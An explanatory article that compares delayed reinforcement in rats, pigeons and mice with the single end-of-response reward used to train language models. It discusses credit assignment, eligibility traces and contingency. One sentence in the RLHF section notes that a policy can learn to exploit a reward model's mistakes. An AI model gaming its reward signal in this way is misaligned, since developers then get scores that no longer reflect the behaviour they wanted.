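# Delay of reinforcement and sequence-level reward in language-model training

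## What do "delayed reinforcement" and "one reward per response" mean?

In the psychology of learning, delayed reinforcement means that a consequence follows an animal's action after some time and changes the animal's behaviour. Psychologists have long known that the delay makes learning harder. "One reward per response" describes how developers train language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. The model produces several hundred words, and the training program assigns a single number, the reward, to the whole text. In both cases, the consequence comes after a series of actions, only some of which had much to do with it.

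Computer scientists borrowed much of this vocabulary from psychologists. *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* (Lambert, Gilbert and Zick, 2023) traces the term "reward" to the study of animal behaviour and to Edward Thorndike's law of effect, the principle that animals tend to repeat actions with satisfying consequences. "Reinforcement" moved from psychology into computing in the 1960s. Because the same word may refer to different mechanisms in the two fields, each term first needs to be defined separately in each.

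### The rat and the lever

Operant conditioning, also called instrumental conditioning, is learning in which the consequences of a behaviour change how often an animal does it. Cardinal and Cheung (2005), in *Nucleus accumbens core lesions retard instrumental learning and performance with delayed reinforcement*, used a simple version to study a region of the rat brain. A hungry rat sat in a box with two levers. Every press of the active lever earned one food pellet, and the other lever did nothing. Both levers stayed available throughout the session, so the rat could press at any time. The pellet arrived immediately for some rats and 10 or 20 seconds after the press for others. The example from here on is a rat with the 10-second delay.

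A reinforcer is a consequence that makes the response it follows more frequent. So the pellet is a reinforcer only if the rat goes on to press more. Johansen, Killeen and colleagues (2009), in *Origins of altered reinforcement effects in ADHD*, stress that something is a reinforcer because of this later change in behaviour, not because of any property it had beforehand. If a rat has just eaten its fill and the pellets don't change how much it presses, they are not reinforcers for that rat at that time.

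The delay of reinforcement is the time between a response and the reinforcer it produces, here 10 seconds. The experimenter sets this delay, but the delay the rat experiences may differ. Suppose the rat presses at second 0 and again at second 7. The pellet from the first press drops at second 10, only three seconds after the latest press. Cardinal and Cheung therefore recorded the time between each pellet and the most recent press before it. They also recorded the time from that press until the rat put its nose into the food alcove, because a rat may not collect a pellet as soon as it drops.

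Closeness in time between a response and its consequence is called temporal contiguity. An immediate pellet has high contiguity with the press, and a pellet after 10 seconds has less. Contingency is something else: the degree to which the consequence depends on the response, whatever the time between them. *Context and Time in Causal Learning* gives a standard measure of it, delta P:

ΔP = P(outcome | action) − P(outcome | no action)

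The vertical bar means "given". The measure runs from +1, where the outcome always follows the action and never comes without it, to −1, where the outcome comes only if the animal doesn't act.

In the example, every press brings a pellet and no pellet comes without a press, so ΔP is 1 − 0 = 1. It would also be 1 with no delay or with a delay of an hour. The rat therefore has full contingency, but the 10-second wait makes contiguity weak. If the dispenser instead ran on a random timer, with a 30% chance of a pellet in any given minute whether or not the rat had pressed, ΔP would be 0.3 − 0.3 = 0. There would be no contingency, but occasionally a pellet would drop just as the rat touched the lever, which would be perfect contiguity.

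Contingency is harder to measure than the formula suggests. An observer can count a rat's lever presses, but the number of times it did *not* press in a minute depends on how finely the observer divides the minute. Gallistel, Craig and Shahan (2019), in *Contingency, contiguity, and causality in conditioning*, call the measurement of contingency problematic and propose a definition from information theory instead. ΔP is still good enough for a lever that follows a clear rule.

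Food dispensers make a noise, and if this click regularly comes just before the pellet, the click itself can begin to strengthen the rat's pressing because it predicts food. Psychologists call such a signal a conditioned reinforcer. An experimenter who sounds the click right after the press and delivers the food 10 seconds later has given the rat an immediate conditioned reinforcer and a delayed food reinforcer.

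### How a 500-token answer gets one score

A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. *RLHF Deciphered* (Chaudhari, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2024) describes this as a series of decisions. The model takes in the prompt and everything it has produced so far, and assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary (about 32,000 in LLaMA, an early family of models from Meta). A program draws one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and feeds the longer text back in. In reinforcement learning, the probabilities for the next token given the text so far are called the model's policy, and each token is called an action.

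Suppose a user asks how many of the whole numbers from 1 to 100 are divisible by neither 2 nor 5. The model answers in 500 tokens. It subtracts the 50 multiples of 2 and the 20 multiples of 5 from 100, then at about token 180 adds back the 10 multiples of 10, which it had subtracted twice. This gives the correct answer, 40. The remaining text is a check, a friendly summary and a restatement of the answer.

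The probability of this 500-token answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. If each token had a probability of 0.9, the answer would have a probability of about 1 in 10²³. A model will therefore practically never produce the same 500-token answer twice, whereas a rat can press the same lever a hundred times in a session. Smaller steps do recur. For example, the model may add back what it has subtracted twice when it solves a different counting problem.

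After pretraining on a large amount of text, a language model tends to continue a question rather than answer it. Developers usually first correct this with instruction tuning, which trains the model to predict each next token in example answers of good quality. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, calls this a per-token update. A 500-token demonstration supplies 500 targets, one per token.

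Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) follows instruction tuning and no longer uses those targets. Instead, people read two or more answers to the same prompt and choose the best one. Chaudhari and colleagues explain that developers ask for comparisons rather than marks out of ten because choosing the better of two answers is easier and more consistent than scoring them. Comparisons also yield more data, because ranking four answers gives six pairwise judgments, while rating them gives four numbers.

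Developers then train a reward model to predict those choices. This is a separate model that takes a prompt with a complete answer and returns one number. The usual formula, known as the Bradley–Terry model, converts the gap between two answers' scores into the probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, and a lead of one point gives 73%. Training adjusts the reward model until its probabilities fit the choices people made. The formula uses only the differences between scores, so a score of 0.7 is neither good nor bad by itself.

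Reinforcement learning starts only at this point. The policy produces an answer to a new prompt, the reward model scores it, and the training program adjusts the policy to raise the scores of future answers. Developers usually keep the policy near its starting point, because the reward model only approximates human judgement and the policy can learn to exploit the reward model's mistakes.

Newer training often replaces the reward model, which estimates what people would prefer, with a program that checks the response. For a counting problem, a short program can compare the final number with the correct answer, 40, and return 1 or 0. For code, a program can run tests. Lambert calls this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards and lists it as the newest kind of post-training, the work developers do on a model after its first training on text. The score comes from a different source,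 but the 500 tokens still share a single score.

That number is a sequence-level reward: one number that scores a complete response. Written out step by step, with R for the score, the rewards in the example are

r₁ = r₂ = … = r₄₉₉ = 0, and r₅₀₀ = R.

*Towards better dense rewards in Reinforcement Learning Applications* (2025) calls this kind of signal sparse because nearly every action has a reward of zero. In RLHF, the signal is sparse because human judges compare finished answers. Chaudhari and colleagues point out that people are unlikely to give feedback on an incomplete sentence.

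A reinforcer is defined by its effect on behaviour, whereas a reward in machine learning is whatever number the designers have chosen to send to the training program. A reward of 0.7 can make the answer more or less probable, depending on what the update rule compares it with.

Credit assignment means working out which of many actions were responsible for an outcome. In the counting example, the step at token 180 determined whether the answer was 40 or a wrong 30, and the friendly summary had no effect on the answer, but the whole response received a single score of 1. Researchers on animal learning face the same problem and use nearly the same name for it. Gallistel and colleagues refer to the "assignment of credit problem", and Johansen and colleagues describe the weakening of conditioning with delay as a problem of allocating credit.

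*From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of credit assignment for language models, gives 500 tokens as a typical response length for early RLHF and for easy mathematics problems. DeepSeek-R1, a model that reasons at length before it answers, averages about 23,000 tokens on problems from the AIME, an American mathematics competition. Models that act as agents, by browsing the web or repairing software, work in turns. In each turn, the model writes a passage of text and the outside system replies. Zhang cites one software set-up that averages 64 turns and 131,000 tokens per task. The usual reward is still a single verdict of success or failure at the end.

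### Three things that "delay" can mean

Whether token 180 is reinforced after a delay, as the lever press is, depends on what one measures.

The plainest measure is clock time. For the rat it's 10 seconds. For the model it depends on the machinery: at 50 tokens per second, the last token comes 6.4 seconds after token 180, and on hardware twice as fast it comes after 3.2 seconds. The training program meanwhile keeps the text on file. If the checking program takes an hour, the same text and the same score go into the same calculation as if it had taken a second. (Some developers let the policy go on learning while scores are outstanding, and then a late score applies to text from an older version of the policy. But what matters there is the number of updates in between, and the hour matters only because it left room for them.)

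Delay can also be measured by counting the actions between a response and its reward. During a 10-second delay, a rat sniffs the tray, grooms, tries the other lever, and presses again. In a 500-token answer, 320 more tokens follow token 180, regardless of hardware speed.

"Delay" can also mean uncertainty about which action earned the reward. Johansen and colleagues illustrate how quickly this uncertainty can grow with an imaginary world that has two possible states at each moment. If you go back *n* steps from the reinforcer, 2ⁿ histories might have led to it, or 1,024 for ten steps. A language model's training program has a complete record of what happened, so the history is known, but a single reward for 500 tokens doesn't show which of them earned it.

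For the rat, these quantities mostly rise together, because a longer delay leaves time for more behaviour, and so for more actions that could get credit for the reward. Johansen and colleagues argue that the events during a delay impair learning, and that researchers use time as a proxy because those events are hard to count. With a language model, the tokens are easy to count, and a developer can change one quantity while holding the others fixed.

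| Change | Clock time | Intervening actions | Uncertainty about the cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rat's pellet comes after 20 seconds instead of 10 | longer | usually more | usually greater |
| The checking program takes an hour instead of a second | longer | the same | the same |
| Faster hardware produces the same 500 tokens in half the time | shorter | the same | the same |
| The score arrives together with a mark on the step that decided the answer | the same | the same | smaller |

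These meanings can differ widely for the last token of the answer. No other token comes between it and the score, so its reward is immediate if delay is counted in actions, yet the token may be a full stop. Rats face a similar situation on a ratio schedule, where they must press a lever several times to get a pellet. Cardinal and Cheung note that the final press on such a schedule is rewarded at once, while the earlier presses are rewarded after a delay. But all the presses are the same act on the same lever, so a rat that credits only the last one still learns to press. The full stop and the step at token 180 are different acts, and a model that became more inclined to write full stops would be no better at counting.

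## How much does delay weaken learning in animals?

In his law of effect, Thorndike wrote in 1911 that an animal's responses to a situation become more likely to recur if they are "accompanied or closely followed by satisfaction". He didn't specify how closely, and the first experimenters who tried to measure this got very different answers.

Perin (1943), in *A Quantitative Investigation of the Delay-of-Reinforcement Gradient*, compares the results of several experiments. John Watson's animals dug through sawdust to reach food, and they learned as easily when they had to wait 30 seconds to eat as when they could eat at once. Warden and Haas found that even a five-minute wait didn't slow maze learning. But Wolfe and Hamilton, in separate experiments, found that a one-minute delay made maze learning much slower.

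Perin attributed the difference between the studies to where the animals waited. Watson, like Warden and Haas, let them into the feeding compartment immediately but covered the dish with a perforated lid to delay eating, whereas Wolfe and Hamilton held them outside the compartment. An animal standing over a covered dish of food has already encountered a conditioned reinforcer, so only the eating is delayed.

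Grice (1948), in *The Relation of Secondary Reinforcement to Delayed Reward in Visual Discrimination Learning*, tried to remove such signals. His rats chose between a white and a black alley, and only white led to food. After either choice, they waited in a grey compartment and then entered a grey goal box, so they could not see during the wait whether they had chosen correctly. Rats fed immediately learned within a few dozen trials. A half-second delay slowed learning considerably. With a 5-second delay, rats needed several hundred trials, and with a 10-second delay, some had still not learned after more than a thousand.

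The test was demanding because white was sometimes on the left and sometimes on the right, so a rat that always turned left still got food about half the time. To do better, it had to give up that habit and learn from a colour it could no longer see when the food came.

### Learning to press a lever

The delay gradient is the curve that relates strength of learning to length of delay. Perin measured one with 116 rats that had to operate a lever for food. Four groups of 25 rats waited 0, 2, 5 or 10 seconds for the food, and a group of 16 waited 30 seconds. Perin recorded how long the rats took to respond on successive trials. Even rats with a 2-second delay sped up more gradually than those fed immediately, and they were still slower to respond after 50 trials.

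The control rats in Cardinal and Cheung's study provide a more recent gradient, for animals that could press whenever they liked. These rats had a sham operation, without the toxin that destroyed part of the nucleus accumbens in the others. There were eight at each delay. Over 14 sessions, the rats with a delay of 10 or 20 seconds increased their pressing more slowly than the rats with immediate pellets and levelled off at a lower rate. If delay made no difference, a gap this large would occur by chance less than once in a thousand experiments. *Hippocampal lesions facilitate instrumental learning with delayed reinforcement but induce impulsive choice* (Cheung and Cardinal, 2005) reports the same two effects in another 16 control rats.

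All the control groups nevertheless came to press the active lever more than the inactive one. Cardinal and Cheung's timings suggest why 20 seconds was not too long. In their control groups, the average time between the last press on the *inactive* lever and a pellet was between 167 and 250 seconds. The last press on the active lever was never more than 20 seconds before a pellet. (Some of that difference is a result of learning, because rats that have learned which lever works seldom touch the other.)

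Dickinson, Watt and Griffiths (1992), in *Free-operant Acquisition with Delayed Reinforcement*, found that hungry rats learned to press a lever for food with delays of up to 32 seconds. To check that the rats were learning about the lever, the researchers compared them with yoked controls. A yoked rat gets food at the same times as a partner that earns it, regardless of its own behavior. Any pressing caused merely by hunger, excitement or regular meals should therefore appear in both animals.

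With a 64-second delay, the rats that earned their food pressed the lever no more than the yoked rats did. But when Dickinson and colleagues put rats in the chamber without the lever before each training session, the rats did learn with that delay. So the longest delay at which rats learn can depend on how familiar they are with the chamber.

Lattal and Gleeson (1990) gave their rats and pigeons even less help. The animals had no previous training in the response and no guidance from the experimenter, and the delay was unsignalled, meaning that no light or sound marked it. They still acquired the response with delays of 10 to 30 seconds. A rat exploring its cage presses the lever by accident, and food drops half a minute later. After many such accidents, the rat presses more often.

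Yet a much shorter delay can cause a human trainer to fail. Trainers usually teach a pigeon to peck a disc, called a key, by shaping. They give food first for a turn towards the key, then for a step closer, and so on until the bird pecks. Lattal's (2010) review, *Delayed Reinforcement of Operant Behavior*, reports that shaping by hand worked when the food came 1 second late and failed when it came 10 seconds late.

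The two results are compatible. Lattal and Gleeson's equipment rewarded one fixed response, which the animal could repeat. A trainer who is shaping behavior has to pick out a movement that may last a fraction of a second, and ten seconds later the pigeon may be facing the other way. The trainer also chooses what to reward next based on what the bird does now, so an error at one step carries over to later steps.

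Animals that learn despite long delays can learn less precisely. When only one of seven levers produced food, rats concentrated their presses on that lever at delays of 0 or 2 seconds, but spread them across all seven at 16 or 32 seconds. Counting total presses would overstate how well the rats with the longer delays had learned which lever produced food.

What happens during the wait matters too. In a 1978 thesis, Barnes trained rats in a T-shaped maze with a one-minute delay between the choice and the food. Rats that spent the minute in their home cage learned which way to turn, and rats that spent it in the maze's start box did not. The delay was the same for both. (Why the place should matter is a question for theories of the gradient.)

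A delay can even help when it carries information. In *Delay of reinforcement in instrumental discrimination learning of rats* (1972), 32 rats had to press one lever after one sound and another lever after a second sound. They learned more slowly when the food came late for all correct responses, or for a random half of them. But they did better when the food always came late for correct responses to one sound and immediately for correct responses to the other, presumably because the different outcomes made the sounds easier to tell apart.

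### Separating delay from everything that comes with it

Delaying a reward usually changes something else as well, such as how often the animal gets rewarded. Suppose a pigeon can earn food about once a minute, and the experimenter adds 10 seconds between the peck and the food. If the next minute starts only after the bird has eaten, it now gets about 51 rewards an hour instead of 60. It may peck less because food has become rarer, even if the delay itself has no effect.

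The problem is worse when every press earns a pellet. A rat that starts slowly gets fewer pellets, so it has fewer chances to learn and falls further behind. Cardinal and Cheung's groups therefore differed after ten sessions both because delay affected how much the rats learned from each pairing of press and pellet and because rats with longer delays had fewer pairings. Perin avoided this by comparing rats after the same number of trials.

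A second complication is that animals often press again during the wait, which shortens the obtained delay, the time between the latest press and the reward. If a rat presses every 3 seconds, the pellet earned by its first press arrives 1 second after its latest press when the delay is set to 10 seconds, and 2 seconds after when it is set to 20. The set delays differ by 10 seconds, but the obtained delays differ by only 1. A gradient plotted against the set delays can therefore make learning look more tolerant of delay than it is.

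One remedy is a resetting delay, in which any press during the wait starts the wait again, so food never comes sooner after a press than the experimenter intended. But the rule also penalises pressing, because each press during the wait postpones the food. Wilkenfield and colleagues (1992) found that, with resetting delays of 16 and 32 seconds, rats pressed an inactive lever more often than the one that produced food. The resetting rule may partly explain this, because only presses on the working lever could postpone food.

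That result raised doubts about whether rats in such experiments had learned the response at all. Critchfield and Lattal (1993) partly addressed those doubts with an experiment in which rats got food by crossing a light beam at the back of the chamber, with an unsignalled resetting delay of 30 seconds. The rats learned to cross the beam and rarely or never pressed a lever that had no effect, so general restlessness can't explain the learning in that experiment.

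Weil (1984) dealt with the reward-rate problem by keeping the rate of reinforcement constant while changing the delay. Sizemore and Lattal compared pigeons' pecking under three arrangements: food straight after a peck, food some time after a peck, and food that came regardless of pecking. Food was about equally frequent in all three, so comparing immediate with delayed food isolates contiguity, and comparing delayed with free food isolates contingency, because only the delayed food depends on a peck. They also showed that an unsignalled delay of one second lowers how fast trained pigeons peck.

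### Keeping up a response already learned

Sizemore and Lattal's pigeons already knew how to peck, so the drop in their rate shows how delay affects maintaining a response, not acquiring one. Delay can affect the two differently. In *Maintenance of responding when reinforcement becomes delayed*, Costa and Boakes trained some rats with immediate food and then introduced a 20-second delay. These rats kept pressing, while rats that had the same delay from the start pressed little throughout. The difference came from what the first group had learned before the delay began.

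A trained response isn't always so durable. *The Role of the Rat Medial Prefrontal Cortex in Adapting to Changes* describes rats that had learned to press for a pellet that became available every 30 seconds on average. The experimenters then raised the delay from 0 to 8 seconds within one session, adding half a second after every four pellets. At 2 seconds, the rats were pressing at less than half their earlier rate, and at longer delays they pressed at about a fifth of it. The fall was reversible, so the rats had not forgotten how to get food. However, these were resetting delays, in which each press during the delay restarted it, so some of the drop may be a sensible response to the fact that rapid pressing postponed the food.

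A brief signal right after the response can offset much of the effect of delay. Schaal and Branch, in *Responding of pigeons under variable-interval schedules*, studied three pigeons that could earn food about once a minute. An unsignalled delay of 1 second lowered their rate of pecking. The experimenters then turned the key red for half a second right after the peck that earned the food, and the birds soon returned to their original rate. With this signal, they stayed close to that rate even when the delay was 3 or 9 seconds.

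The result is also good evidence that the delay, not less frequent food, reduced the pecking. Adding one second to a one-minute cycle reduces the frequency of food by less than 2%, and the red light restored the pecking without making food more frequent. The sample was tiny, but each bird was compared with itself.

The longest delay in Lattal's review comes from Ferster and Hammer (1965), whose baboons kept responding for food that came 24 hours later. The delay was signalled, and the baboons had been trained to respond under it. Dickinson's rats, which failed at a delay of 64 seconds, had to discover without a signal that the lever did anything. Because the baboons only had to continue a response they had already learned, the more than thousandfold difference in delay doesn't show that baboons are that much more patient than rats.

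Very short delays can raise the rate of responding, contrary to what Thorndike's law would suggest. Lattal describes experiments in which an unsignalled delay of about half a second had this effect. Pigeons often peck in quick bursts, so a second peck may easily fall within that half-second. Food then follows two rapid pecks instead of one, and the bird may be learning to peck in bursts. The higher rate therefore doesn't mean that delayed food is a stronger reinforcer.

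### Choosing a later reward

Animals can also know perfectly well what each option brings and still prefer the one that comes sooner. Psychologists study this by offering a small reward soon or a larger one later. Oliveira, Green and Myerson (2014) found that pigeons were indifferent between 8 pellets now and 16 pellets after a delay of as little as 10 seconds. A common formula for such preferences is

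V = A / (1 + kD)

where V is the present value of the reward, A is its amount, D is the delay, and k is a number that describes how steeply the animal discounts delay. To make 16 pellets in 10 seconds worth the same as 8 pellets now, k must be 0.1 per second.

The formula also predicts that preferences can reverse. With the same k, 8 immediate pellets have a value of 8, and 16 pellets in 12 seconds have a value of about 7.3, so the pigeon should take the smaller reward. If both delays are 20 seconds longer, the values become about 2.7 and 3.8, and the pigeon should choose the larger reward. Rachlin and Green (1972) found such a reversal. Pigeons that had to commit some time before either reward was due switched towards the larger, later one.

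A delay can improve choice if it comes before the reward for either option. Zentall, Case and Berry (2017) let pigeons choose between one helping of food and two helpings in succession. The pigeons failed to learn to choose two helpings when the first came immediately, but developed a strong preference for that option when the first came 20 seconds after the choice. In Grice's task, a 10-second delay had stopped some rats from learning at all.

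None of these choices directly measures how well an animal learns that its action produced a reward. Cheung and Cardinal tested both this learning and the ability to wait for a larger reward after destroying the hippocampus, a brain region involved in learning about places. In the lever task, delays impaired these rats less than they impaired the controls. A separate set of rats chose between one pellet immediately and four pellets after a delay of up to 60 seconds. A new trial began every 100 seconds whatever the rat chose, so taking the single pellet saved no time. The rats without a hippocampus took the larger reward when neither was delayed, but were much worse than controls at waiting for it.

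At 20 seconds, the lesioned rats pressed more than the controls, but the difference was not statistically reliable. The effect of the lesion did change reliably with the delay, partly because the lesioned rats pressed less than the controls when the food was immediate. Even so, a lesion can make animals worse at choosing delayed rewards without making them worse at learning from them.

### When the consequence comes hours later

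All these experiments used food as the consequence. In the 1960s, John Garcia and Samuel Revusky studied rats that drank a sweet solution before a drug or radiation made them ill. The rats later avoided the taste, even when the illness had begun hours after the drink. Many psychologists found this hard to believe, because Grice's rats had trouble learning when food was delayed by only seconds.

Taste aversion differs from lever pressing in several ways. A rat learns that a taste predicts illness, which is closer to Pavlov's dogs learning about a bell than to learning that a press produces food. The illness is also unpleasant, so the rat drinks less instead of more. And learning over the long delay doesn't work for every pair of events, since rats readily connect a taste with later sickness, but not a light or a noise. The aversion still weakens as the illness comes later, but over hours,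 whereas Grice's gradient ran over seconds.

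## Why does delay weaken learning in animals?

A rat can connect a drink with an illness that starts hours later, yet it may fail to connect a white alley with food that comes after ten seconds. The length of the delay can't explain that difference by itself. Researchers have offered four explanations for the effect of delay. The animal's record of its response may fade before the reward arrives. Learning may depend on signals that occur between the response and the reward. The reward may strengthen whatever else the animal did while it waited. A late reward may also be weaker evidence that the response produced it. All four could be partly right, and many experiments fit more than one.

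### A fading trace

An eligibility trace is a record, usually a fading one, of recent actions or events that determines which of them a later reward can reinforce. Neuroscientists have looked for such traces in synapses, the junctions where one neuron passes signals to another. When the neurons on both sides of a synapse are active together, they cause a temporary chemical change there. This change doesn't strengthen the connection by itself. Neurons release a burst of dopamine after an unexpected reward, and if it arrives while the change lasts, the connection grows stronger. In slices of tissue from the nucleus accumbens, dopamine can have this effect for a period of about one second.

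Yamaguchi, Maeda and colleagues (2022), in *A behavioural correlate of the synaptic eligibility trace in the nucleus accumbens*, tested whether living mice have the same limit. They held each mouse's head still and delivered water straight to its mouth, so that the timing of the reward was certain. In each of 180 trials, the mice heard a half-second tone and got water. They learned to lick at the tone if the water came within a second of its start, but the seven mice tested at two seconds did not.

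The researchers found the same one-second limit when they replaced the tone with pulses of laser light that directly activated nerve fibres running into the accumbens, which suggests that the limit does not come from the time the brain needs to process a sound. In this version, mice that had failed to learn with a two-second delay learned the next day with a one-second delay. The learning also depended on the accumbens. When the researchers blocked an enzyme that neurons there need to strengthen their synapses, the mice no longer learned, while blocking it in the prefrontal cortex made no clear difference.

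A one-second trace is far too short to explain how rats learned to press a lever for food that came 32 seconds later. Yamaguchi and colleagues cite longer traces elsewhere in the brain, of about 5 seconds in the neocortex and 10 minutes in the hippocampus, and they point out that a series of events could build up a trace that one brief tone can't. The accumbens must somehow contribute at longer delays too, because Cardinal and Cheung found that destroying its core slowed rats' learning when food pellets came late. Still, the explanation can fit any gradient if the trace can be whatever length each task's results require. It also doesn't obviously explain why rats tolerate a 64-second delay better after spending time in the chamber without the lever.

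In *One-shot learning and behavioral eligibility traces in sequential decision making*, Lehmann, Xu and colleagues (2019) looked for a trace in people's choices. In one version of the task, participants moved through a series of pictures by choosing one of two actions at each, until they reached a picture that showed a reward. In the first round, the program took everyone to the reward in three steps whatever they chose, and from then on it treated those choices as correct. In the second round, half the participants returned to the picture that had been two choices away from the reward. They repeated their earlier choice 85% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

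A single reward strengthened a choice even though another choice came between that choice and the reward. A general tendency to repeat choices does not explain this result. In a control test, ten participants returned to a picture without any reward in between, and they repeated their choice 56% of the time, which was statistically indistinguishable from guessing.

This result counts against any learning rule in which a reward at first changes only the last action and its effect spreads back one step with each repetition. *State-transition-free reinforcement learning in chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes)*, by Sato, Sakai and Hirata, describes similar evidence from earlier work, in which people learned from delayed outcomes in a task where passing value back along a chain of situations would not have helped. But a person who consciously remembers the sequence would make the same choices as one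 whose synapses hold a fading trace, so the 85% is weak evidence about what kind of record people keep or how quickly it fades.

### Signals that bridge the gap

Clark Hull, a learning theorist of the 1940s, thought that food could strengthen a response directly over a short delay, and that conditioned reinforcers accounted for learning over longer ones. Kenneth Spence went further in 1947, proposing that delayed food has no direct effect on the response and that every apparent case of learning with delay depends on a conditioned reinforcer that immediately follows the response.

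The click of a food dispenser can act as a reinforcer. An event that regularly comes before the click can then become a reinforcer too, so the reinforcing effect can spread back from the food to the response.

On this view, Grice's rats had so much trouble because everything they met during the wait was grey, whichever alley they had chosen. Grice found that other rats learned faster when they ate in a goal box of the same colour as the correct alley. So did rats that had to move differently through the white and black alleys, which was meant to make the two choices feel different. The view also fits Schaal and Branch's finding that a half-second red light restored pecking in pigeons, even when the food came 9 seconds after the peck.

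That red light raises a difficulty, though. It went off 8.5 seconds before the food. If a pigeon can learn that a flash predicts food across 8.5 seconds of nothing, delay has not stopped it from connecting the flash with the food, and the theory still has to explain how. It has moved the gap from between the peck and the food to between the flash and the food. (It may be easier to learn about a flash than about a peck, because the bird pecks all the time and the flash is rare. But that is an argument about evidence, and it belongs to a different explanation.)

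A signal can also help without being a reinforcer. In 1979, Lieberman, McIntosh and Thomas interrupted rats in a maze with a light, a noise or handling right after they made a choice. The interruption followed both right and wrong choices, so it couldn't have reinforced the right one in particular. Yet when food was delayed, these rats learned better than rats that weren't interrupted. The researchers proposed that the interruption marked the choice in the rat's memory, making it easier to recall when the food came.

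Spence's theory has the most trouble with unsignalled delays. Lattal and Gleeson's untrained rats and pigeons learned with such delays of up to 30 seconds. A defender can say that the feel of the animal's own movements served as the signal. That may be true, but an experimenter can hardly remove those sensations to find out. *Reconceptualized Associative Learning* (Gallistel, 2025) describes a maze experiment by Lett that makes this defence harder. Lett immediately took each rat out of the arm it had chosen and, an hour later, put it back in the stem of the maze, where it found food only if it had chosen correctly. The rats learned to choose the correct arm even though the stem gave no hint of which way they had turned.

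### Other behaviour gets the credit

Whatever a rat does during the delay, such as grooming or sniffing the tray, is closer in time to the pellet than the press was. Lattal's review treats this as an important reason delayed reinforcers work badly, because the food strengthens the behaviour it happens to follow and the rat then spends time on that behaviour instead of pressing.

The seven-lever experiment by Escobar and Bruner lets us count some of this competing behaviour. With a two-second delay, a rat has little time to reach a second lever before the food comes. With 16 or 32 seconds, it can easily press a neighbouring lever while it waits, and the pellet may then strengthen that press too. This would explain why rats with long delays spread their presses over all seven levers. But they would also do so if they had learned only that pressing levers produces food, without learning which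 one. To distinguish these explanations, we need to know which lever each rat pressed last before each pellet, not just the total presses on each lever.

Competing behaviour may also explain why rats in Barnes's maze learned when they spent a one-minute delay in their home cage but failed when they spent it in the start box. A rat in the start box keeps exploring part of the maze, so the turn is no longer the last thing it did there before finding food. The turn is still the last thing if the rat waits in its home cage. Lett's rats also spent their one-hour delay outside the maze, which may be partly why they learned over a delay that would be too long for learning in a lever box.

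Competing behaviour does not explain why delayed food strengthens the earlier press at all. The press may be strengthened partly because it comes before every pellet, whereas grooming comes before some and sniffing before others. Over many pellets, the press would then receive more credit than any of its competitors. But this works only if each press still receives a little credit ten seconds later, which requires the animal to keep some record of it.

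Delay also weakens learning when there is no learned response for other behavior to compete with. In Yamaguchi and colleagues' experiment, mice with their heads clamped learned about a tone and got water whatever they did. It's hard to see what the mice could have done in two seconds, but not in one, that would have interfered with learning.

### Weaker evidence

In the 1960s, Robert Rescorla gave rats occasional shocks and played them two-minute noises. Some rats got shocks only during the noise, at an average of 0.26 per minute. Others got shocks at that rate during both the noise and the silence. Both groups got shocks equally often during the noise, but only the first group came to fear the noise much more than the chamber itself. Temporal contiguity between noise and shock was therefore not enough, and shocks also had to be more likely during the noise than during the silence.

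Rescorla described this as a difference between two probabilities, much like ΔP, so it too depends on how finely one divides up time. At 0.26 shocks a minute, a two-minute stretch has about a 40% chance of containing a shock, while a one-second stretch has a chance of about 0.4%. Nothing in the rat's experience decides which length is right, and as the stretches get shorter, the probability goes to zero. The rate remains 0.26 per minute throughout. Gallistel therefore measures contingency with rates, and calls their ratio the informativeness of the cue:

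informativeness = rate of reinforcement during the cue / overall rate of reinforcement in that place

Gallistel gives the example of an animal that has spent 6 quiet hours in a chamber when a noise comes on, followed one second later by a shock. The overall rate is one shock per 6 hours, or 21,600 seconds, while the rate during the noise is one per second. The base-2 logarithm of the ratio between these rates is 14.4, so the noise carries 14.4 bits of information about when the shock will come. (Each bit corresponds to halving the expected wait.) Gallistel also applies a statistical test that works with a single event. It puts the probability of such a close match by coincidence at 0.27%, so one shock would be enough to justify fear of the noise.

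If the shock had come after a minute of noise, the ratio would be about 360, or 8.5 bits. The delay weakens the evidence because many more things can happen in a minute than in a second, so a shock somewhere within that minute is less of a coincidence. But if the quiet period were also sixty times longer, the ratio would be back to about 21,600. The ratio depends only on the delay relative to the usual wait, which is what Gallistel means when he says that learning doesn't depend on the timescale.

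Responses work in much the same way. Suppose a rat presses a lever about once every 100 seconds, and each pellet drops 10 seconds after the latest press. Gallistel compares that delay with the usual time between presses, which represents how far back the rat would have to look to find a press from a random moment without a pellet. The usual time is ten times the delay, so the ratio is 10. With a 20-second delay, it is 5. For taste aversion, the comparison is between the few hours since the new taste and the months the rat had lived without ever feeling sick.

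The ratio also predicts how fast animals learn. Studies of pigeons in the late 1970s showed that the number of cue-reward pairings they needed depended on the time between rewards divided by the length of the cue. eLife's *A matter of time* reports that Harris and Gallistel have since extended this finding to rats. If a five-second cue comes before food about every 20 minutes, Gallistel expects most animals to respond the second time the cue appears. Cutting the pause between cues to five seconds lowers the ratio to 2, and the animals should then need more than 60 times as many pairings.

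Animals can even learn about a cue that never comes together with food. In *Learning depends on the information conveyed by temporal relationships between events*, Balsam, Simpson and colleagues (2024) gave rats pellets at random times, but only when a tone was off. The rats learned to check for food mainly in the silence. With an 80-second tone, they learned faster when the silent periods averaged 20 seconds than when they averaged 80, although the longer periods contained more pellets. The ratio predicts this difference. When food is available for only a fifth of the time, the end of the tone signals food at five times the overall average rate, compared with twice that rate when food is available half the time.

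#### One press, and food sixteen minutes later

Gallistel and Shahan (2024) applied the idea to lever pressing in *Time-scale invariant contingency yields one-shot reinforcement learning despite extremely long delays*. They first left rats in the chamber for a long time without a lever or food, so that both food and pressing would be rare. When the lever appeared, a rat's first press produced food 2 minutes later in one experiment and 16 minutes later in another. Further presses during the wait had no effect. Each rat had a yoked partner, as in Dickinson's experiment.

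In most pairs, the rat that had earned the food pressed more often than its partner after the first reinforced press. The ratios for these rats were between 6 and 32, high enough for some animals to learn from one pairing of a cue and food.

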